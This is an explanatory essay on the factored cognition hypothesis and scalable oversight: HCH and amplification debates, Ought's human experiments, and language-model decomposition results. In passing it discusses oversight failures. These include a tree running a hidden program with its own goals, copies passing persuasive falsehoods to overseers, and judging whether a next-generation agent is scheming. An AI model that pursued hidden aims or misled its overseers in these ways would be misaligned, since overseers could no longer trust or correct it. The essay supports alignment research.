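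He was even more worried about the tree's aims. If the copies are good people but the rules they follow happen to run a program with its own goals, their goodness has no effect on those goals. Letting each copy break the rules whenever something looks wrong doesn't help, because none of them knows what the calculation is for. The program might also discover which messages win the copies' approval, and people with a single day to think are easy to fool.

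A tree can also fail in less dramatic ways, without anyone in it meaning harm. In one of Zhu's examples, the person at the top wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of helpers proposes increasing the number of views as a subgoal. Another group pursues that subgoal competently without knowing what it is for, and triple-counts all the views.

Christiano replied that he had never relied on the principle that good parts make a good whole. In his view, a system goes bad when something inside it optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak systems that don't do this, combine them in ways that add ability but not harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that amplification fails if nobody can find such combinations, and thought the dispute was about how far people can decompose cognitive work. His reply implies a stricter requirement for decomposition, because the existence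 of a suitable tree isn't enough if the easiest one to find contains a blind search for whatever gets results.

The two also disagreed about where improvement comes from. Christiano had offered AlphaGo as a model for amplification. AlphaGo looks ahead through possible moves, learns to predict the results of its search, and then searches again with better predictions. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who won, independently of the network's own judgment. He imagined a network without access to that result, which could choose better moves by thinking for longer, but only up to a point. A second network could learn to reach the first one's conclusions immediately and continue from there, but it would soon get stuck at the same level. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that people, even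 with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one day each would ever invent the wheel.

Yudkowsky doubted the same universality that Zhu assumes in the ladder. Christiano suggested finding simple tasks on which his and Yudkowsky's intuitions differed and trying them out. Ought later did roughly this with groups of volunteers.

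### Choosing the split

Wentworth's 2022 objection is about the person who divides up the work. He accepts that people divide some work very well, as in production lines and competitive markets with interchangeable products. But he thinks that finding a good split is usually the hard part, and that real organisations are bad at it. A plan for aligning AI that depends on decomposition requires people to split every subproblem, and then the subproblems of those subproblems. A single one that people can't split may be enough to make the plan fail. Even if people can handle 999 subproblems in 1,000, a project that needs 1,000 of them to succeed independently will succeed only about 37 per cent of the time.

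Wentworth has also suggested that each part of a good split should involve only a few components of the system, ideally one. For example, engineers can design a car's radio without knowing much about its brakes, but they can't hand the car's weight to a separate team, because every component contributes to it. This may be why he is much more optimistic about splitting up mathematics than about anything involving the real world.

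Wei Dai, a computer engineer who is himself sceptical of HCH, questioned whether the failures of organisations are a good guide to how HCH would perform. Economists' usual explanations of waste in firms and markets depend on people having different interests, whereas all the copies in HCH want the same thing. The tree also has unlimited labour, so it can use as many coordinators as it needs.

Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still have to find out how their choices burden one another. He had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone was selfish, but they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely to be honest about the risks they took, but they spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They eventually ended most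 of the negotiating by agreeing that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. Dai conceded that such information takes a lot of work to gather, but didn't see why that should matter to a tree with unlimited free labour.

Someone else proposed devoting 90 or 99 per cent of the work in the tree to coordination, oversight and training. That would bankrupt a company, but a tree where each copy asks ten subquestions would need only one or two more levels. Wentworth objected that the same copies would have to do this extra work, and that designing good incentives and oversight is about as hard as the alignment problem itself, so free labour doesn't help much if the copies don't know how to organise it.

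Copies with shared aims can also pass on persuasive but false messages. Wentworth imagined a copy far down the tree who ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is compelling enough, the copy above will pass it on, and so will the next. A large tree will contain several such messages even if they are rare. Copies who receive competing messages pass on the one they find most convincing, so a message that reaches the top has been chosen this way several times.

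Zhu had mentioned a similar danger, a strangely compelling argument that makes well-meaning agents behave unpredictably, and two remedies that Christiano was hoping to develop. Security amplification aims to reduce the number of inputs that can make a group of agents go wrong. Reliability amplification combines agents who are right perhaps 80 per cent of the time into a group that is almost always right. For example, a majority vote among 11 such agents will be right about 99 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. But copies of one person don't make independent errors, so an argument that fools one will probably fool most of the 11. Dai expected HCH to work better than a company because everyone in HCH is the same person, which is also a reason to expect its mistakes to spread.

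One commenter suggested giving the copies a laboratory so that they could test many of the claims they receive and catch some persuasive falsehoods early. Wentworth had already warned that people tend to avoid tests that might prove them wrong, partly by reflex, and he expected the copies to do the same even with no career at stake.

Harth finds a limit to delegation inside every node. A copy that can't see how to split a question may ask other copies for suggestions, but it still has to think of asking and then judge the replies. However much a copy delegates, it always has one step left that it can't split and must take alone. If it tries to delegate that step, the copy that receives the new question faces the same problem.

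How much this matters depends on how hard the remaining step is. In long multiplication, that step may be just adding a few digits, and it gets no harder as the numbers grow. In Zhu's recipe for mathematical problems, it might be noticing which feature of the problem is important, which can require the insight the recipe was meant to replace. Zhu is betting that the step can always be made small enough for a person to do.

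### The argument in 2026

Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the original debate paper, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Irving is now chief scientist at Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), published in November, opens with a survey of their disagreements, in which each man stated beliefs the other might reject and the other raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Irving raised his hand high when Yudkowsky said that aligning systems smarter than people was beyond the reach of current human institutions, or anything close to them. They later spent part of the 90 minutes on scalable oversight, the family of methods that includes amplification and debate.

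Yudkowsky's claim about institutions is broader than his 2018 objection. Someone could believe every hard question has a suitable tree and still expect companies in a hurry to use a bad one. People who doubt the hypothesis may also have more faith in methods that don't rely on decomposition. In 2018, Yudkowsky thought Christiano's scheme didn't work, but still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

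Irving also has worries, and in June 2026 he told Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, success with decomposition on tasks people can check may reveal little about tasks they can't. People would then have to rely more on arguments like Zhu's to believe that the tree still works.

In 2018, Christiano said his research was making continuous, significant progress. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview with him and reports that by November 2026 he thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find a solution themselves, in which case people will need some way to check it.

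## What happened when people worked as such a tree?

Until the summer of 2018, Ought had tested factored cognition with only one person at a time. Ought (2018) described informal trials in Mosaic, its web app for building trees of questions, in which the user split up a question and then answered the parts. The user remembered the original question while answering the subquestions, so these trials couldn't show how much harder the work becomes when people are isolated from each other. Ought conceded that it should already have run simple experiments with several people.

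### Reading questions, 90 seconds at a time

Late that year, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Each person saw one part of the tree at a time and usually had 90 seconds to work on it.

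A question that takes one person five or ten minutes took the group at least an hour or two. The group finished only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. In its update, Ought called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" based on this evidence, and added that the sessions had probably not reached the core difficulty of the problem.

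The sessions changed how Ought ran its experiments. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought began to limit how much they could read and write instead, for instance to 400 characters of each. It also introduced "oracles", participants with the full background and unlimited time. Oracles directly answered the subquestions that a tree could obviously handle, which left the other participants more time for those it might not.

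### Ten minutes on someone else's program

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a looser arrangement that Ought also tried, from September to November 2018. Volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need some mathematics and a working program. One of the simpler examples is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player got the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. Every ten minutes, a new player took over the notes and code, until someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

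The 103 volunteers worked for 48 hours in total and solved four of the 40 problems they started. They spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, while Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes to solve one. The relay appears to have done worse than a single player would, but the experiment had no control group of people working alone. Goldhaber and Evans also spread the players across so many problems that 15 got five turns or fewer, and some players couldn't have solved problems of this kind under any conditions. They concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

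The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on one problem and failed to solve it. Their program had to keep track of which digits a number contained, but one faulty line left out the first digit. The mistake remained because no player could understand the whole program well enough in ten minutes to find it.

One player recalled opening ten-page documents and spending the entire turn reading. This player got the most done when someone had left a job that could be done without understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Other players labelled their notes so that their successors would know what to skip, or gave up a turn to tidy the document. On one problem the relay solved, three players in a row built quickly on each other's work.

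The relay is a weak test of an HCH tree because every player saw the whole problem and nothing made them split it. A strong player could also ignore the notes and solve it alone. A participant told Wentworth that this was how problems usually got solved, and usually by the same person. If so, some of the four successes don't count in favour of factored cognition. Goldhaber didn't think the experiment supported much of a conclusion, since the failures could be due to the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

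### From doing the task to checking an expert

In March 2019, Ought began asking participants to judge other people's answers instead of producing their own. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that a participant who would previously have listed all the nouns in a sentence now had to say which of two proposed answers was better.

Ought made the change for several reasons. If an expert or a trained model can already answer a question well, a tree doesn't need to reproduce that ability. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. And any interesting task needed an extremely large tree. Ought could have shrunk the tree by letting oracles answer the easy branches, and let an adversary choose which branches to open in search of one where the method failed, but the result would have been close to a contest between experts.

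In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album without reading the review. Two experts who had read it proposed different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to get a wrong answer accepted. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. The experts answered each question with another pair of rival answers, which went to a new judge. This continued until a judge felt able to choose without asking more questions. The experts could argue as they liked but couldn't invent quotations from the review or misstate where a quotation came from.

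By October, more than 60 people were spending a total of over 150 hours a week on these experiments, and Ought still hadn't shown that the method worked reliably. In one tree, 22 participants completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months, but nobody reached an answer to the top-level question. Ought then told the two experts to agree on a single path to explore and concede the rest of the tree, which made the exercise much more like debate.

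Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but many of the strategies participants found worked only for this game and these reviews. Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested that the judge always ask the experts how to choose between their answers, and then follow that procedure. Ought thought this and other proposals had useful ideas but none was sufficient. It decided to design strategies itself and test them on single-layer trees.

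Stuhlmüller explained around this time that the experiments so far were meant to improve the set-up, which changed a lot from week to week, not to collect data on whether factored cognition works. Ought published its first proper dataset in January 2020.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

Saunders and colleagues at Ought picked 51 of Roger Ebert's film reviews at random for *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read each review and wrote a claim about it that they thought was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The same expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, and a second expert chose quotations from the review to undermine that argument.

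Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw short quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the expert supported the claim with subclaims and supported each subclaim with quotations. Some judges saw a subclaim and its quotations, while others estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. No judge read the review, and each was meant to see a single step of an argument.

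The judges gave 2,722 probability estimates for the 49 claims with enough data at every step. To combine the estimates for each step, Ought had to choose which one to use, such as the median or a lower one, and how high it had to be for the step to pass. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. Ought then looked for the settings at each depth that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of the accepted claims true:

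| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting everything would have been right about half the time, so the improvement is real but modest, and part of it comes from choosing the settings after seeing the data. The best settings for depth 2 used the estimate from roughly the most doubtful judge of each step and required it to exceed only 23 per cent. When Ought used the median judge and a threshold of 75 per cent, accuracy dropped to 55 per cent. The results also don't establish that depth 2 is better than depth 1, the comparison that matters most for a hypothesis about deep trees.

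Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50 per cent for most steps, even where the expert knew the claim was false.

To study the mistakes, Ought used intermediate settings, under which nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. In eight of the nine, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. For example, one expert claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited it was spreading. Both were accurate, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and the review had no sentence to quote about missing evidence.

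Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The expert supported it by quoting phrases that called them "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer was describing immature adults. Someone who read the whole review would know this from remarks scattered through it, such as a mention that one of the film's characters was a college graduate. The judges saw only about 200 characters of quoted text from each side, while a full review might run to 5,000 characters.

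True claims were also harder to support when the evidence was scattered. In one film review, a paragraph describes scene after scene of small cruelties suffered by the main character and leaves a favourable impression of the film, although no single sentence praises it. Six of the 12 true claims that failed had indirect or ambiguous evidence like this, which is hard to fit into a small tree. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed substantially to eight of the 12 failures.

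Ought expected larger trees to help with indirect evidence, but they would also give a true claim more chances to fail. Judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims, with about four steps each. That is roughly the result one would expect if each sound step had a 19 per cent chance of being rejected, independently of the others. At that rate, a sound tree with 20 steps would pass less than 2 per cent of the time. This estimate is crude because some of the steps were faulty, but it suggests that judges would need to be much more reliable before deeper trees could do better under this rule.

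Saunders and colleagues listed many limitations. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the study and had instructions to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. The claims were also close to what the reviews said, so the results may not apply to conclusions that need more inference. The instructions to judges changed slightly during the study. Many judges saw several steps of the same tree, although Ought discarded the estimates of those who said this had influenced them. Some depth-2 judges could read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1.

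### What a small tree can test

The film study tested only whether people can check a tree. Its experts had read the reviews and knew which claims were true, so nobody had to find an answer by splitting up the question. Participants in the SAT sessions did have to do this, but there were far too few of them to resemble the trees supporters have in mind. Working a combined 150 hours a week, the participants in Ought's 2019 experiments would have needed about 36 years to complete the tree of 1,111,111 nodes described earlier.

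Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, discussed this gap with Harth, who had begun publishing on factored cognition in November 2020. Harth doubted that HCH would find good decompositions, partly because people improve their decompositions as they learn. Shah replied that a billion people, let alone the 10³⁰ that amplification might approximate, would reason nothing like an individual, and that something closer to brute-force search would become feasible.

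Harth concluded that, on Shah's view, amplification could work even if no group of people with limited time could ever solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. Shah agreed, and didn't expect a small group to solve such an exercise without additional tricks, such as storing answers for reuse or automating some of the splitting. Shah thought Ought had picked tasks where success would help make a case for safety, and had not been looking for tasks where failure would show that factored cognition doesn't work.

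Such an experiment is informative mainly if it succeeds. Suppose a small group would solve the textbook exercise 30 per cent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5 per cent if it is false. Starting from even odds, a success would raise the odds in favour of the hypothesis to six to one, while a failure would lower them only to about three to four.

Shah had also predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played it, estimating that one hard problem would take more than 1,500 players. Someone who expects small groups to fail and large trees to succeed has no reason to change their mind when a small group fails. Wentworth objected in 2022 that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He accepted that the pattern might change at enormous sizes, but said that without a further reason to expect this, it was "the sort of argument you could make about anything".

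A group's small size explains some failures better than others. Ten people may fail to find a decomposition that a million would find. But a large tree consists of the same kind of steps as a small one, so if people can't tell sound steps from unsound ones, adding more steps won't help. Experiments with a few dozen people can measure whether people can tell the difference and whether accuracy rises as trees get deeper. The closest Ought came to either test was its film study, which found judges unreliable, though they were untrained and Ought suspected that its instructions were unclear. OpenAI's experiments with human debaters on physics questions bear on the same problem.

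Small experiments can also be too easy. Stuhlmüller admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in Ought's usual examples, which split a question into obvious parts, such as the quantities needed for an estimate. To solve problems far beyond the ability of the person at the top of the tree, people would in effect have to specify general methods for learning and for reasoning with new concepts, which he thought harder to get right. A group that learned to answer SAT questions reliably would have given little evidence that people could specify such methods.

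### Why Ought moved to language models

LessWrong's *Ought* page lists only one later report on human trees, the write-up of the 2018 relay. By November 2020, Ought was writing about automating forecasts, and in December it invited people to test a research assistant based on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released that year.

In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought's staff said choosing a task for the human experiments had been about as hard as choosing the method to test. They had considered essays, SAT questions, film reviews and forecasting. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or a simpler task would have tested it better. Their findings seemed to depend heavily on the task and seemed unlikely to hold in real use. A product for researchers gave them a definite set of tasks to split up, such as finding out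 whether a study used a placebo.

Stuhlmüller regarded this as a continuation of the human experiments, now that language models could do some of the participants' work. In the same session, Ought acknowledged that the models of 2022 were barely good enough to stand in for crowd workers, and that this limited what it could learn from them.

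## How far do AI systems get when work is split into small steps?

Ought's volunteers could fill only a tiny part of the trees that supporters of factored cognition have in mind. Language models can fill much more, since a program can call one a million times, but a larger tree also has more steps where a mistake can occur.

### How errors add up and how votes remove them

Suppose a worker must get all *n* steps of a task right, and gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The task then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 99 per cent, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

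Repeating each step can fix this. If three workers do every step separately and the next step uses the majority answer, a step fails only when at least two workers are wrong. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, so the chain of 100 steps succeeds 97 per cent of the time. With five workers per step, it succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time.

Like the majority votes in reliability amplification, these figures depend on errors being independent. An average of 99 per cent could also mean that a model always gets 99 of the 100 steps right and the other one wrong. Every run would then fail, however many copies voted. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a step 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three copies will be wrong 65 per cent of the time, and a vote among 11 will be wrong 75 per cent of the time.

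Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits how much combining them helps. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini on tasks such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. Each model got a little over a third of the questions wrong. Both were wrong on about a quarter of the questions set aside for testing, roughly twice as many as if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The correlation between a model's errors and those of a group of human raters was 0.41, so people added more new information than a second model did.

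### Early tests

The research group EleutherAI tested factored cognition on GPT-3 with arithmetic problems such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. GPT-3 saw ten worked examples and then either gave the answer at once or worked outwards from the innermost bracket. In a second test, each function depended on several values of a simpler function. GPT-3 listed the values it needed, separate calls to the model calculated them, and another call combined the results, much as in an HCH tree.

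| Test | Depth | Correct with steps | Correct directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | 1 | 66% | 15% |
| Nested brackets | 2 | 39% | 4% |
| Nested brackets | 3 | 17% | 2% |
| Branching functions | 1 | 22% | 3% |
| Branching functions | 2 | 6% | 1% |
| Branching functions | 3 | 1% | 0% |

Splitting helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell sharply as depth increased. The formula *p*ⁿ explains only part of the fall, because *p*, the chance of getting a single step right, also fell. In the bracket test, the share of wrong steps rose from 34 per cent at depth 1 to 80 per cent at depth 3. GPT-3 had to copy the rest of the expression at every step, and by depth 3 nearly half of its responses were malformed, mostly because of unbalanced brackets.

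The branching test may understate what GPT-3 could do. In each worked example that EleutherAI published for the combining step, one of the two supplied values is wrong, but the calculation uses the right value without noting the correction. Examples like these could teach a model to ignore the answers it receives from lower levels of the tree.

EleutherAI also tried word problems with five possible answers. GPT-3 scored between 21 and 22 per cent, barely better than guessing, even with worked solutions to imitate. Solving these problems requires choosing a relation such as distance = speed × time, a step the worked solutions often left out.

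In 2021, OpenAI used decomposition to summarise whole books. A model summarised short passages, then repeatedly summarised the summaries until one covered the whole book. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) counts this as an early success on a realistic task. The task was also forgiving, since a book summary can be useful despite a few mistakes.

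### A million moves without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, nearly as many as the nodes in the six-level HCH tree described earlier. In 2025, leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks grew.

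Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a wrong move. Each call to the model received only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, which went to the next call.

MAKER doesn't take a fixed number of votes. It keeps asking for answers until one is ahead of every other by *k* votes. If the right answer has only one wrong rival, it wins with probability

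1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)ᵏ).

A model that is right on 99 per cent of moves would get every move right about 34 per cent of the time with a lead of three votes, and 99 per cent of the time with a lead of four. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model without special training in reasoning. It made roughly one error in 1,000 moves, so a lead of three was enough.

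The votes have to come after every small step. If each call made 1,000 moves at 99 per cent accuracy per move, only about one call in 23,000 would get all of them right, so the system would need a very large number of calls before any correct answer could build a lead. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per call.

Even in this uniform task, some errors were correlated. In a trial on 10,000 random positions, the model never failed on the same position in two runs. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong around one time in ten. The system discarded answers that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format, which made it less common for the first two votes to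 both be wrong.

MAKER supports only part of the factored cognition hypothesis, because every prompt contained the strategy. A short ordinary program could also have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight, and their experiment tests only execution. Voting is also harder on tasks that need insight, because a program can easily check whether two moves are identical but can't easily check whether two research plans are equivalent. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, a version of MAKER proposed its own ways of splitting the problem and voted on those as well, with promising results.

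Meyerson and colleagues see the central open question as whether there are important problems that nobody can feasibly split this way. They point out that everything a model does already breaks down into elementary operations on a chip, and they hope for a decomposition between that level and the whole problem whose steps are still in words. A decomposition into chip operations is as useless to a judge as the tree that does a network's arithmetic by hand.

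### Letting the model choose the split

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model choose how to split up the task. They store a long text as a variable in a programming environment, so the top-level model sees only the text's length and a short extract. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and sends pieces to further model calls. The variable serves the same purpose as the pointers in Ought's version of HCH.

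They tested this on a set of questions with labels to assign. One task requires labelling nearly every entry and combining the results. A harder one asks for all pairs of entries that meet some condition. At depth 0 the model can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls can do the same in turn. The scores are out of 100:

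| Task and main model | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Pairs, GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Labels, Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Pairs, Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5's score on pairs is the clearest sign so far that deeper trees can do better, which Ought's film study couldn't establish. But there were only 20 pair questions, and more than half of the improvement came at depth 0, where the model couldn't delegate. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, did worse at depths 2 and 3 than at depth 1. It often wrote code with syntax errors, and each extra level made it more likely that an error would spoil the result.

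Splitting a problem badly can also give worse results than not splitting it. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 alone solved 39 per cent and the recursive version solved 51 per cent. But the recursive version did worse in mathematics, where it scored 6 per cent against 26, and in computer science, where it scored 11 against 40. With hints about how to divide the problems, it reached 32 per cent in mathematics, 46 in computer science and 66 overall. It did best in chess and logic, at 99 per cent each with hints, although some of that may come from being able to run code.

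In *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, Zhang, Li and Khattab (April 2026) drew a broader claim from such results. They argued that existing models were good enough for the next leap in capability, and that progress was limited by how people combined calls to them. Models do badly on problems unlike those in their training, but a system could still solve such a problem if every call received a familiar problem and dividing up the original one was also a familiar task.

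The mismanaged geniuses hypothesis resembles the factored cognition hypothesis, but it requires the steps to be familiar to the model, not understandable to a person. A system could confirm it with steps that no person could judge, so its success would only partly support the version that matters for oversight, in which a person can follow the steps. When decomposition works well, it can also make a model's stated reasoning more faithful, as Xu and colleagues note, but higher accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this.

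In the post's main example, a small model, Qwen3-4B, had to find eight items hidden in a text of a million tokens. As a recursive model, it solved almost none of these tasks at first, but it solved all of them after training on texts of 32,000 tokens with one hidden item. *Recursive Language Models* describes a similar experiment with 64,000 tokens and two items. The model had learned a way of splitting the text that worked at any length. Searching a text is easy to split into steps, but the reasoning problems that GPT-5.2 did worse on when it chose the split itself are harder to divide. Hints from people helped a great deal on those problems, even though the post calls people bad managers of models.

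### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics is the strongest test of divided work because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Agents can prove different parts separately and join them safely, since any part that passes the check proves its statement.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. The following month, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that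 its agents took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

These agents worked from existing human proofs, so mathematicians had already done most of the work of splitting the argument into steps. The people in Zhu's ladder to Fermat's theorem, by contrast, have to discover the proof. A few dozen agents working for weeks are also more like a company than a tree of people with 15 minutes each. The two projects are good evidence that many workers can assemble a huge argument correctly, but weaker evidence about whether they can find one in small steps.

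AI systems also found proofs of results that no one had proved before. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even good approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to compute. The proof had a Lean certificate, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that hardly anyone had understood any of the released proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for her whole career, found the paper unreadable without help from an AI and its central construction alien. By 30 October, Aaronson had posted about a talk she gave on the proof.

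People made sense of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis much faster. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition says that at least one of three variables, or their negations, is true. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. On 26 October, OpenAI announced an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, with a Lean proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), dated a day later, describes an algorithm found by a Claude model. Its page on the mathematics site Hexagon is labelled "Human understanding: some parts".

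Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs with weaker bounds. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to readers who wanted to understand the argument (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Fortnow hadn't checked OpenAI's proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was false. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an even simpler refutation.

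Experts also quickly understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. Swayne (2026) reported the result on 6 November in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. Two days later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The proof also had a Lean certificate.

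People can have a certificate that a proof is correct without understanding the proof. Lean establishes that a theorem, as written, follows from the axioms, but a person still has to check that the written theorem means what people think it means. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the Lean statement of OpenAI's result and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. Szeider also found that the algorithm that attains the paper's main bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm will never speed up a real calculation. Someone who knew only that the proof had passed Lean's check could easily have expected it to lead to faster software.

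People might follow every line of a very long proof and still have no idea why the theorem is true. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reported in November that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. At five seconds a line, reading the proof would take about 24,000 hours, or 12 years of full-time work. Divided into 15-minute sessions, that is less than a tenth of the six-level HCH tree.

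These proofs fit the factored cognition hypothesis better than the tree that carries out a network's arithmetic, because they exist only for true statements. Mathematicians already knew that such trees exist, since any theorem that follows from the axioms has a formal proof, whether or not anyone has found it. In 2026 people learned that AI systems can find these proofs for very hard problems, and that experts can sometimes, within days, turn the result into an argument they understand. The doctor who can tell at a glance that an eye will heal badly, however, has no list of axioms from which the prognosis follows.

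### When the parts are right and the whole is wrong

Outside mathematics, someone has to decide how much each piece of evidence counts. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could defeat a popular plan for making advanced AI safe. Under the plan, AI agents gradually take over alignment research and help judge whether the next generation is safe to deploy. The judgment is a probability that the next agent isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). Irving, who proposed debate, is a co-author.

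They imagine ten research papers that each suggest the next agent is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Some invented numbers show what this can do. Suppose that, if the theory is right, each paper has a 90 per cent chance of a favourable result when the agent is safe and a 30 per cent chance when it isn't. Ten favourable results would then multiply the odds of safety by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, and that in this case all ten papers come out favourable whatever the agent is like. The same results then multiply the odds by

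(0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1),

which is only about four. Every paper could be accurate about its own experiment, and a judge who treated them as independent would still be wrong by a factor of more than 10,000.

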